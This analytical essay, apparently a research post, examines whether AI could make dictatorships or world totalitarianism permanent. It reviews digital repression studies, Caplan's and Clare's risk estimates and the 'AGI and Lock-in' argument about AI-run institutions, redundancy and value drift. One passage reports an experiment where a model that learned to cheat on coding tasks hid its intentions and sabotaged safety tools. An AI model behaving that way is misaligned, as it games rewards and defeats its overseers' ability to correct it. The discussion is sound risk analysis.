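Nearly all of the decline comes from coups becoming rarer. That trend began before most dictatorships had much internet to monitor, so although surveillance can help a ruler catch disloyal officers, the end of the Cold War is a more likely cause. Afterward, the superpowers had less reason to sponsor coups, and Western governments pressed coup leaders harder to hold elections. Military regimes, which tend to be the shortest-lived kind of dictatorship, became less common. That change would raise the average lifetime of dictatorships even if every other kind stayed as fragile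 as before.

The surviving dictatorships may also have been sturdier to begin with, because many regimes that depended on Soviet troops or foreign money had fallen around 1990. Frantz and colleagues mention another possibility, that dictators learned to hold elections without losing them.

This evidence doesn't rule out that digital technology may have helped regimes survive. Phones and social media made protests easier to organise, so protests might have brought down more regimes than before if governments hadn't found digital ways to respond. To find out, researchers have to compare regimes that used such methods heavily with regimes that didn't.

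### Digital repression and survival

Frantz and colleagues made this comparison using experts' yearly ratings of each country. They combined six ratings into an index of digital repression: how much a government censors, monitors and shuts down social media, how often it shuts down the internet, how much it filters websites, and how widely people use state-controlled platforms. They then looked at what happened the following year. Using the same year would have been misleading, because an expert rating Tunisia for 2011 knew that protesters had toppled its dictator that January.

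Digital repression did seem to reduce protest. When a dictatorship's digital repression score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of facing any protest the next year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58 percent. Torture and political killings tended to increase with digital repression instead of being replaced by it, probably because surveillance helps a regime choose its victims.

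The results for survival were much weaker. Regimes that scored one unit higher on digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. If the repression caused that difference, it would lengthen a regime's mean lifetime from about 26 years to about 40. But the result was not statistically significant in two other standard models. When Frantz and colleagues followed the same regimes over time, the risk of collapse barely changed as digital repression increased.

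The second comparison is more informative because it removes lasting differences between regimes. North Korea, for example, has the highest score, but its regime was already half a century old in 2000, and hardly any of its people can use the internet. A government strong enough to control the internet that tightly would probably be hard to overthrow anyway. But with only 41 collapses, the second comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

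Kendall-Taylor and colleagues also point out that the regimes that survived to 2017 had much higher average digital repression scores than the 37 that collapsed. This comparison is probably unfair, because digital repression increased everywhere over the period. Seven of the collapsed regimes, including those in Mexico, Peru and Taiwan, ended in 2000, four years before Facebook existed, so they had no chance to build up a high score.

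The index is also uncertain, because it correlates only weakly (0.17 to 0.25) with three outside measures of internet shutdowns and filtering. Frantz and colleagues suggest this may be because some of those measures pick up local shutdowns, while their experts rated whole countries.

### Facial recognition in China

The index mostly covers censorship and shutdowns, so it provides little evidence about AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) provide better evidence in *AI-tocracy*. They matched Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition systems with 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats across China between 2014 and 2020. After unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings), the local police tended to buy more facial recognition in the next quarter.

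This makes it hard to tell whether the systems work. Police buy them where they expect trouble, so the places with the most AI could have the most unrest even if AI reduces it. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather. Thunder, rain and poor visibility affect whether people protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in China, and the police can't control them. The researchers used an algorithm to find the combinations of weather that best predicted unrest, then checked whether such weather had a smaller effect where the police already owned more AI. Their main estimate was

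effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A,

where A is the prefecture's existing stock of police AI, in standard deviations above the average. One standard deviation more AI therefore reduced the effect by a quarter. High-resolution cameras made no clear difference by themselves, but AI and cameras together reduced the effect by at least half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no significant effect, so the result is unlikely to reflect only richer or better-run local governments.

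This is fairly good evidence that facial recognition suppresses local unrest, although the main estimate is only borderline statistically significant and the police did not choose locations for the systems at random. It doesn't show whether facial recognition helps the regime survive, because the regime was never close to falling in those years. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, after years of investment in surveillance, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and the government dropped most of its restrictions within weeks.

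Protests brought down 10 of the 44 dictatorships that fell between 2000 and 2017, and elections brought down another 19. By a rough calculation, if AI prevented a quarter of the collapses caused by protest, the rate at which dictatorships fall would drop by about 6 percent, and their mean lifetime would rise from about 26 years to 28. A technology that prevented every defeat by protest or election, and changed nothing else, would raise the mean to about 77 years.

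*AI-tocracy* also describes how the effect could grow. Two years after winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest, an AI firm had produced about 49 percent more software than it otherwise would have, including commercial products. A regime that buys AI to control protests may therefore be able to buy better AI later. This could make the regime's risk of ending fall over time, as MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" requires, but only if the improvements also protect it from coups, wars and its own mistakes.

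### Would AI make dictators worse informed?

AI could make those mistakes more likely. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that it can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their ideology and giving them a less accurate picture of the world. People in a dictatorship hide their opinions, and officials send good news upwards. A system trained on that material learns the official version of events. The government then acts on the system's predictions, which produces more distorted data. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but people harmed by them can protest, sue or vote, so the bias is more likely to come to light.

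*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models a problem that dictators had long before AI. In its model, repression makes a dictator safer for now but makes losing power later more dangerous. The dictator therefore starts to choose subordinates for loyalty over competence, so bad decisions become more likely and nobody well informed is in a position to stop them. Surveillance also leaves gaps in what a dictator knows, since cameras can record who joined a protest but not the hidden thresholds that Kuran described, which are how many others must protest before each person will join.

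Frantz and colleagues expect technology to help with this problem. They note that Chinese censors often leave up complaints about local corruption, because these show the central government which officials are performing badly. Data from phones and payments may also reveal discontent that people would not admit to a pollster.

The political scientist Eddie Yang has tested part of the pessimistic argument with data on Chinese censorship. Models trained on more heavily censored material were worse at recognising what the censors would want to remove, especially during crises, when people said what they really thought. Adding material from outside China helped, which matters more now than in 2022 because today's language models are trained on text from all over the world. Such a model could give a dictator better information than any minister could, provided the regime didn't train it to agree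 with official doctrine.

Yang's test covers only one task. Nobody knows whether AI makes a dictator more likely to start a disastrous war, and such decisions are too rare for a similar experiment. But even a small yearly risk of a fatal mistake would add up over a long period.

### Dictatorships that have fallen since 2017

At least seven of the 52 dictatorships that Frantz and colleagues list as in power in 2017 had fallen by the end of 2025: those in Armenia, Malaysia, Sudan, Gabon, Botswana, Bangladesh and Syria. That is a little under 2 percent a year, about half the rate for 2001 to 2017. But the count leaves out dictatorships founded after 2017, and new regimes are often the most fragile. It also depends on the definition of dictatorship. Frantz and colleagues include Botswana, where one party had won every election since independence in 1966, but the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research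 centre that rates how democratic countries are, considers it a democracy.

Two of these regimes fell in 2024 despite heavy digital repression. In Bangladesh, Sheikh Hasina's government cut off the internet in July and security forces killed hundreds of protesters, but the army was unwilling to keep shooting and Hasina fled in August. In Syria, rebels advanced from the north-west to Damascus in less than two weeks, as government soldiers abandoned their posts and Bashar al-Assad's foreign allies failed to save him. Both regimes were among the 20 highest scorers on Frantz and colleagues' index, as was Sudan's, which fell in 2019. Tunisia's had ranked third before it fell in 2011. These cases show that digital repression isn't enough to save a regime, though it may still help.

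*Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire, 2026) notes that a US raid removed Venezuela's ruler, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Surveillance of Venezuelans did not protect him from a foreign military. Much of the regime remains, however, and Kaire suggests that its insiders may gain influence as a result of his removal.

Autocracy has nevertheless been spreading. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, up from a low of 82 in 2004. The number of closed autocracies, which don't hold real multiparty elections, rose from 22 to 35 between 2019 and 2025. But these counts can rise because democracies are breaking down, even if dictatorships last no longer than before. If the lifetimes of dictatorships had more than doubled and new ones kept appearing at the old rate, the number of dictatorships would eventually more than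 double too, but so far it has grown by 12 percent since 2004.

Newer research mostly documents what governments can do with AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) says language models can already do many of the jobs in a surveillance system, such as classifying posts and mapping social networks. It cites OpenAI's report on users who had ChatGPT debug code for a tool to monitor social media. Their promotional material described sending the results to Chinese embassies. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (2023) called the effect of digital technology on dictatorships "empirically understudied". Its effect on how long they last still seems understudied, since neither of the 2026 papers measures survival.

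### From 25 years to a thousand

Suppose the original claim is right after all, and the mean lifetime of a dictatorship has risen from ten years to 25. With a constant hazard, the chance of lasting a century would have risen from 1 in 22,000 to about 1 in 55. That would matter a great deal to the people living under these regimes, and would be a good reason not to rely on base rates from before 2000. But the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be about 4 in 10¹⁸. To raise the mean to a thousand years, the hazard would have to fall by another factor of 40.

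If the mean lifetime of dictatorships grew two-and-a-half-fold every fifty years, it would reach a thousand years in about two centuries. But a single rise doesn't establish a trend, and this one came mostly from a decline in coups that can't be repeated on the same scale. Coups caused only about 9 percent of collapses after 2000, so eliminating them entirely would add less than three years to the mean.

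The weak results for digital repression don't refute the mechanism argument either, because it concerns much more powerful technology. Hasina and Assad still needed willing soldiers, and these datasets include no regime with automated forces.

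## Two numerical estimates of lasting world totalitarianism

No totalitarian government has ever ruled the whole world, so there is no base rate for how long one would last. Two writers have nevertheless estimated the probability of lasting world totalitarianism. The economist Bryan Caplan put it at 5 percent in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). The researcher Stephen Clare gave a figure of about 1 in 30,000 in the first version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published in June 2024. Caplan's figure is about 1,500 times as high, but the two cover different lengths of time, and Clare has since revised the estimate.

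### Why Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism softened

Caplan calls a government totalitarian if it tries to remake human nature, which requires it to control nearly everything its subjects do. Ordinary authoritarian governments have often been durable, but the main totalitarian ones were short-lived. Caplan asks whether their short lives were inherent or accidental, and admits that there are very few cases. The Soviet bloc was so interconnected that the collapse of all its regimes counts as roughly one data point.

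Caplan thinks totalitarianism could have lasted much longer than it did. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so he would probably have ruled for life if he had avoided the war. Stalin and Mao ruled for life, and their regimes were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. He argues that totalitarianism softened because the next leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people. Deng Xiaoping effectively privatised farming. Gorbachev's moderate reforms then escalated until the Soviet Union broke up.

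Caplan's main explanation for the change of heart is that people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. Senior officials, including the rulers' eventual successors, were the most likely to see this for themselves, so they lost faith in the system. A regime could avoid this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from the rest of the world and eventually fall so far behind that other countries could remove it at little risk.

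This fits the evidence that a dictator's death usually changes policies more than it endangers the regime. North Korea fits less well, since power has passed from father to son twice without much softening, and no foreign country has overthrown the regime, although South Korea is now vastly richer. Caplan also suggests that the Politburo could have saved the Soviet Union in 1985 by considering only hard-liners for leader. But a hard-liner would have inherited the same lagging economy, so by Caplan's reasoning this might only have postponed the problem.

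### What would make it last

A world government would not have to choose, because its officials would have no freer country to envy and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that stagnation might even help, because rulers can follow a rule against all change more easily than a rule against only the changes that threaten them. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, could also be stable, as long as none broke up and produced a country that liberalised.

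Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically, perhaps through regional unions modelled on the European Union, or through agencies set up to deal with global dangers. An environmental agency with enough power to do its job, for example, would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. The worry is that such a government might later become totalitarian. When Caplan previewed his chapter on Econlib in 2005, a reader named Herb Kahler replied that despots usually justify taking extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world state would not have. Caplan cites a similar idea from Orwell in the chapter, that hostile regimes prop one another up, but never considers what it implies for a single world state. The objection has some force, though despots can also use domestic enemies as an excuse, as Stalin did.

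Caplan doesn't think better surveillance would make totalitarianism last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, so public resistance was already under control. The main danger to the regime was a secret sceptic who rose through the party. Caplan is therefore more worried about brain scans that could expose such people, drugs that make people docile, and genetic testing or engineering that could keep independent thinkers out of the party or prevent their birth. Life extension would also let a regime avoid a risky succession, although Sandberg's model suggests it would help the average dictator only modestly.

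Caplan discusses AI mainly in a footnote. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology could use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan considers this highly implausible because modern communications would stop the country from keeping its monopoly long enough. Clare takes the possibility much more seriously.

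### Caplan's probabilities

The 5 percent is the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. Caplan also gives four conditional probabilities:

| If | Chance of lasting world totalitarianism |
|---|---|
| Nothing further is known | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to choose | 3% |
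| The same screening exists, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

None of these estimates comes from counting past cases, and Caplan says they involve guesswork. They depend much more on the number of countries than on genetic screening. In his estimates, government control of screening roughly triples the risk, while going from today's number of countries to a single one multiplies it by 250.

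The numbers also allow a check for consistency. Let T be lasting world totalitarianism and W a world with only one country. Then

P(T) = P(T | W) × P(W) + P(T | not W) × P(not W).

The second term can't be negative, so 25 percent of P(W) can be at most 5 percent, which limits the chance of a single world state to 20 percent. Yet Caplan also calls world government "likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If "likely" means 60 percent, the overall risk should be at least 15 percent. Perhaps Caplan used the word loosely, but a reader who accepts both the 25 percent and the prediction of world government should reject the 5 percent as too low.

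Caplan's 25 percent is high by historical standards. On Ciliberti's curve, an empire has a 3.5 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Even with four successive world governments, all totalitarian, the chance that at least one lasted that long would be only about 13 percent. Caplan must therefore be assuming that a world government would be much harder to bring down than past empires. That is reasonable if competition brought those empires down, but it is an argument based on why they fell rather than on how long they lasted.

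Caplan repeated his 5 percent estimate on Econlib in 2008 and added that the scenario was not worth losing sleep over. He doesn't appear to have revised the estimate since.

### Clare's three factors

Clare breaks the risk into three steps and multiplies their probabilities. 80,000 Hours revised the profile in response to feedback, and the current version, last updated in October 2024, uses different steps and numbers.

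| Version | Step | Chance | What the number rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Someone eventually invents an AI system that gives its controller a decisive edge over rivals | 10% | Judgement about AI |
| First | A totalitarian state invents it first, or the state that does so becomes totalitarian | 3% | Judgement about politics |
| First | That state uses AI to entrench its rule perpetually | 1% | Judgement about AI |
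| Revised | Future technology, particularly AI, makes entrenchment technically possible | 25% | Judgement about AI |
| Revised | A leader or group tries to use it to entrench their rule | 25% | Judgement about motives, with historical examples |
| Revised | They gain a decisive advantage over rivals and succeed | 5% | Judgement about AI and about resistance |

The first version gives 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000, which Clare rounded to 1 in 30,000. The revised version gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.003125, or 1 in 320. The profile gives this as 0.3 percent, "or about 1 in 330", because it rounds before converting. The estimate rose roughly a hundredfold within about four months. In August 2024, between the two versions, 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) described the chance as "much less than 1%", which fits either estimate.

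Neither version calculates any of its factors from a historical frequency, and history is used only as background. For example, Clare notes in the profile that about half the world's countries are autocracies, and that the largest empires controlled only a fifth to a quarter of the world's land. Those facts could help estimate the 3 percent in the first version, but Clare doesn't derive it from them.

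The chance of success, at 5 percent, has the most room to rise, although doubling any one factor would double the result. If success were certain, the total would be 6.25 percent, while making either of the other two steps certain would raise it only to 1.25 percent. Clare says that the 5 percent could be much higher or lower. The record argument and the mechanism argument also conflict most directly over this number, since the mechanism argument implies a far higher one and the record argument implies one close to zero.

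The 25 percent chance that somebody tries seems too low. It assumes the technology already works, and it covers about a century in which many dictators could presumably use it. The profile describes Chinese emperors who took immortality potions, and Kim Il-sung and Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev, who spent public money on living longer. But more attempts would not raise the total proportionally, because many of the extra ones would come from weak rulers who would be unlikely to succeed.

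Multiplying steps can also miss some of the ways an outcome could happen. In one of the profile's four routes to stable totalitarianism, a single large country falls under a permanent dictatorship while the rest of the world carries on. Its rulers wouldn't need to invent the technology first, because they could buy, copy or steal it. Clare suggests that taking over one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. But the calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals, which this route doesn't need, so the 0.3 percent estimate seems to leave out what may be the most likely case.

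### Would other countries resist?

Clare estimates a low chance of success partly because the rest of the world would have strong reasons to stop a permanent totalitarian superpower. The profile suggests that some of NATO's military spending, which totaled almost $1.2 trillion in 2023, could count as effort to stop one.

David Althaus, who co-wrote an essay on the dangers of malevolent leaders, objected to this after reading the first version. Autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War, and as Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela have more recently. Althaus estimated that autocracies control 20 to 25 percent of the world economy, and suggested as a naive extrapolation that they might end up with a similar share of the future. Other countries might let this continue if they would lose too much by attacking, or if they cared more about sovereignty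 and non-interference than about the people living under these regimes. He agreed that a totalitarian regime was very unlikely to control most of the future, but thought the chance of one permanently controlling a significant part of it might be above 1 percent.

Another reader replied that today's autocracies share no ideology and cooperate only while it suits them. The reader thought their alliance might break up once the United States stopped policing the world, much as the Allies split into two hostile blocs after World War II. Althaus answered that hatred of Western secular democracy could keep the autocracies together as long as Western countries remained influential.

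The history of the Second World War supports both sides. Stalin's pact with Hitler in 1939 helped Germany conquer much of Europe, but it collapsed within two years, and the Soviet Union then did much to defeat Hitler. Althaus's argument doesn't require autocracies to stay allied, however. A dictatorship can survive if other countries decide that removing it isn't worth a war, and a government with nuclear weapons can make that an easy decision. The objection is therefore strong against the idea that outsiders would prevent permanent dictatorship in one country. It is weaker against Clare's estimate, which concerns a regime with a decisive advantage over its rivals, because such a regime would threaten other autocrats too.

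Clare's revised profile still relies on other countries' incentives to resist. Hadshar (2025) gives a different reason to doubt that resistance would happen in a newer 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*. Hadshar agrees that almost everyone, including most powerful people, has an interest in preventing a small group from using AI to take control. But if AI progress is very fast, or if the group hides its actions, people may not understand what is happening in time to act. The newer profile ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, while Clare's gives stable totalitarianism a lower priority. The higher ranking doesn't revise Clare's estimate, because extreme concentration of power need not be totalitarian or permanent.

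### Comparing the two numbers

| | Caplan | Clare, first version | Clare, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must arise within | 1,000 years | No stated limit | About a century |
| Must last | At least 1,000 years | Perpetually | Indefinitely |
| Main route | A world government that turns totalitarian | A state with a decisive lead in AI | A leader or group with a decisive advantage, probably from AI |
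| Steps multiplied | None | Three | Three |
| Result | 5% | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 320 |

If Caplan's risk were spread evenly over the thousand years, it would be about 0.5 percent per century, not far from Clare's revised 0.3 percent. But Caplan expects world government to take centuries to form, so most of that risk should come later, and Clare is probably more worried about the next hundred years. The numbers are also similar partly by coincidence, because Caplan doubts that Clare's main route is possible, and Clare's arithmetic has no separate term for a world government that forms peacefully and then becomes totalitarian. Someone who took both routes seriously would have reason to estimate a higher risk than either author for the same period.

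The number of steps probably also lowers Clare's estimate. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so splitting an event into more steps tends to lower the result when their probabilities are multiplied. Caplan's single overall judgement avoids that problem, but critics have less to check.

The required duration could matter most. Hilton (2022), the 80,000 Hours profile that Clare's replaced, described Caplan's 5 percent as the risk of "perpetual totalitarianism" and called the true risk much lower, since most long-lasting regimes would eventually end. Caplan's estimate was only for a regime lasting a thousand years, so he and Hilton may not have disagreed. Under Gott's rule, a regime that had lasted a thousand years would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a million. Caplan's 5 percent would then become 1 in 20,000 for a million-year regime, which is close to Clare's first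 estimate. But if AI can keep a regime stable for a thousand years by removing the causes of collapse, it might also do so for a million, in which case the 5 percent would hardly shrink.

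## The argument that AI removes each past cause of instability

Clare's estimate depends heavily on whether a regime with a decisive lead could use AI to entrench itself, which Clare gave a 5 percent chance. The most detailed case that AI would make this possible is Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, which dates from October 2022. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make three claims in it, all of which assume that AGI exists:

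1. People could store a detailed description of almost any set of values and keep it for a very long time without losing information.
2. With enough investment, they could build an institution out of AI systems that would very probably keep pursuing those values until something outside stopped it, or until the values themselves called for it to stop.
3. If the countries with most of the world's wealth and military strength jointly created such an institution and armed it against outside threats, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

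The condition in the third claim is demanding. A dictator who runs one country among many doesn't meet it.

### Why the old causes might lapse

The historical part of the argument takes four causes that brought down past governments and gives a reason why each might stop operating.

| Cause | Past examples | Why it might lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Defeat in war ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign enemies |
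| Ageing and death | New leaders changed the direction of communist rule in the Soviet Union and China | Medicine might end ageing, and AI systems don't age |
| New technology that favours new values | Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread | Inventors will eventually run out of major technologies to discover, and an overwhelmingly dominant power would be safe even before then |
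| Internal rebellion | Soldiers launched coups or let revolutions succeed | Loyal AI systems would replace the soldiers, and everyone else would be too weak to rebel |

Foreign intervention includes influence as well as invasion. Japan had almost given up guns when an American fleet arrived in 1853, and the Japanese government then decided to rearm. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that nobody has ever formed one, but they think this is weak evidence about the future because the technology to run one is fairly recent.

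The reasons in the table's last column depend mostly on two conditions. One is that a single power dominates the world, which would remove the threat from foreign enemies, from rivals who benefit from new technology, and from rebels among the general population. The other is that AI systems are reliably loyal, which would remove the threat from disloyal soldiers and, if AI systems do the governing, from the deaths of rulers. If either condition failed, several of the four causes of instability would return together.

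### Storing goals and correcting errors

Removing the old causes of collapse wouldn't be enough if people lost track of the institution's original purpose. Writing preserves only a little of what people valued. We can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about gene editing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest storing the institution's goals in a mind instead. This mind could be a whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of a particular person's brain) or an AI system that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the institution's founders. Whenever a new dilemma came up, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask it for a ruling.

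A mind stored on a computer is a long string of digits, and redundancy can protect digits almost perfectly. Suppose nine copies of a system vote on each decision, and each copy is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least five copies are:

P(majority wrong) = Σ C(9, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99⁹⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 5 to 9.

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of nine. The total probability that the majority is wrong is about 1 in 80 million per decision. With nineteen copies, it would be about 1 in 10¹⁵. An institution that used nine copies and made one critical decision a year would have a 99 percent chance of going a million years without a wrong majority.

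The redundancy needed to protect a computation grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a computation with a trillion steps needs roughly twice as much as one with a million.

This result depends on the copies making errors independently. Suppose that one error in ten comes from a flaw that every copy shares, perhaps from their common training. The shared flaw then makes all nine copies wrong in 0.1 percent of decisions, so the majority errs about once in 1,000 decisions instead of once in 80 million. Adding more copies with the same flaw doesn't help. The institution that made one critical decision a year would now get one wrong after about 1,000 years on average. Even if only one error in 10,000 were shared, the majority would err about once in a million decisions, which is still 80 times as often as with independent errors.

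Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge the assumption and consider it fair for small hardware faults, but not for larger events such as a meteor that destroys a whole computer. They propose keeping copies in many distant places. This would protect the institution against meteors and earthquakes, but not against a flaw that all the copies share.

### Preventing value drift

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. Value drift, a gradual and unintended change in a system's goals, can still happen when everything is working as designed. An AI system that governs has to keep learning about the world. If its goals are mixed in with the rest of its knowledge, as people's seem to be, learning could change them. A system ordered to obey "the legitimate government" could go wrong without any fault in its memory if its concept of legitimacy shifted.

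An experiment by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shows how far such changes can spread during training. According to IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, Anthropic trained an experimental model on real coding tasks. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do this. The research paper attributes this behaviour to the model learning to cheat on the tasks. A perfect backup of that model would have preserved the bad behaviour as well.

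Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore propose several ways for an institution to stay on course even if individual AI systems drift:

- It could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state that it had tested thoroughly.
- For important decisions, it could start many copies of the original system, give each the evidence in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. If the answer depended on the order, something would be wrong.
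- Systems that had to learn a great deal, such as engineers, could work under copies that had learned less and had to approve every new design.
- Testers could put systems through simulated crises and inspect their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.
- If some argument reliably corrupted the systems that heard it, simpler systems could learn to recognise the argument and block it.

A very cautious institution could go further and stop all philosophical inquiry, or even all technological progress, so that it never faced a question it couldn't answer from its original values. But the ageing sun will make Earth uninhabitable in one or two billion years, and a society that stopped developing technology too early would be unable to leave.

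These methods should work well against random drift, where each copy goes wrong in its own way. They seem less likely to work against systematic drift. A reset restores the original system along with any flaw it had at the start, and a supervisor with the same flaw might approve designs it should reject. The institution can block dangerous arguments only after somebody notices they are dangerous. It would need tests that catch the flaw before it matters, and nobody yet knows whether such tests can be built.

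### A dominant institution

The remaining mechanism is an institution with uncontested military and economic power, whose AI systems do every job it needs, from commanding the army to producing energy. People couldn't hurt such an institution by going on strike or refusing orders, so they would have to attack it, but it could assign an AI system to watch each of them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that using AI to watch everyone would be affordable. In 2022, renting eight advanced AI chips, which together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain, cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, and watching eight billion people about $700 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Ten years at the fastest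 of those rates would reduce the annual cost to $2.3 trillion, and AGI could also make the world much richer.

They doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or escaping into space and founding a civilisation there. It could also let people change its policies by voting, as long as they couldn't overthrow it.

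Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Toby Ord estimates that the risk of one causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse is about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, human civilisation would have a 37 percent chance of surviving for a million years. A civilisation run by AI should have a much better chance, because large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are dangerous mainly when dust blocks the sun and kills crops, and computers can run on nuclear power.

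### How confident the argument is

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are confident in the claims about storing information and keeping a dominant institution in power. They are less sure that people can build loyal AI systems and prevent drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but concede that they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift.

They are most confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating. Over billions or trillions of years, it might meet an alien civilisation at least as powerful as itself. Setting aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly justify giving this possibility at least a 20 percent chance.

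That 20 percent is the chance that such a society is possible, not the chance that one will exist. If trillion-year stability had a 20 percent chance of being possible, and people had a 10 percent chance of achieving it if it was, the overall chance would be 2 percent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say little about how likely people would be to achieve it. They suggest that almost nobody might want to create an institution whose goals they could never change, even if they later changed their minds. But many people might want to make some things permanent, such as basic human rights or a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation.

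### Does the argument screen off the record?

The list of four causes is presented as incomplete, and if it is, the record of past regimes still matters. The list leaves out some mechanisms Scheffer and colleagues suggest, such as environmental degradation and institutions that extract wealth from the population. It also doesn't obviously cover rulers who dismantle their own system, as Gorbachev did by accident. Suppose these unlisted causes accounted for just 5 percent of the hazard facing Ciliberti's empires, and AI removed the other 95 percent. An empire would then last about 6,000 years on average, and its chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 10⁷³.

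But the argument can also cover causes that nobody has listed. If an institution keeps copies of its AI systems, records and resources all over the world, then only a global catastrophe or an intelligent opponent can destroy it. A famine or bankruptcy in one region wouldn't destroy it, and a competent institution would notice slower problems and correct them. Past collapses are weak evidence against this argument, since no past state could keep spare copies of its whole government.

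The risks that remain are mostly new. All the copies could share a flaw, or their values could drift together. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their main uncertainty about defending a dominant institution is cybersecurity, because a hack could do worldwide damage in a very centralised world but not in a decentralised one. Old empires had no computers, so we can't estimate this risk from how long they lasted. In that sense the argument does make much of the historical record irrelevant, but a forecaster who sets aside the rate at which past regimes fell has no new rate to replace it, and no reason to assume that the new rate is close to zero.

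The record of past regimes also remains relevant to the period before the institution is stable. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman don't claim that AGI would make stability possible immediately, since sufficiently reliable systems could take longer to develop. Until then, a regime would still depend partly on people and have rivals and ageing leaders. AGI could also speed up the inventions and power struggles that cause wars, so a single year could bring far more upheaval.

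If this transition lasts 30 years, a regime that fell at the average rate for Ciliberti's empires would have a 90 percent chance of surviving it. If political events happened ten times as fast, the chance would be 37 percent. Rulers would have a strong reason to invest in stability early, if only to stay in power for their own lifetimes, and they could extend it step by step, as in MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity". But they would have to do this while the old causes of collapse were still operating, perhaps faster than ever. Any particular regime is therefore less likely to become permanent, although the one that replaces it still could.

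### The argument from a fixed yearly chance

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman regard a fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state as a solid reason to expect society to stabilise some of its features in the end. If that chance is p, the probability of having entered such a state within n years is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 0.1 percent, this gives 63 percent within 1,000 years and more than 99 percent within 5,000.

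The mathematics is correct, but history doesn't support that value of p. If p had been 0.1 percent in each of the 5,000 or so years that states have existed, the chance of reaching today without a permanent state would have been less than 1 percent. Defenders of the argument can reply that the necessary technology didn't exist. That's reasonable, but it means that p has already changed at least once, so they can't simply assume that it will stay fixed from now on.

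The result depends heavily on how p changes. In each row below, the yearly chance starts at 0.1 percent. In the middle row, it falls to half that after a century, a third after two centuries, and so on.

| The yearly chance | Within 1,000 years | Within 1 million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | 63% | Almost 100% | 100% |
| Falls ever more slowly | 21% | 60% | 100% |
| Halves every century | 13% | 13% | 13% |

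If the chance of entering a permanent state halves every century, almost all the danger comes in the first few hundred years, and a society that gets through them will probably never enter one. The chance could fall this way if the main danger is the short period when one group has powerful AI and others have no defence against it, or if governments gradually get better at stopping anyone from seizing power.

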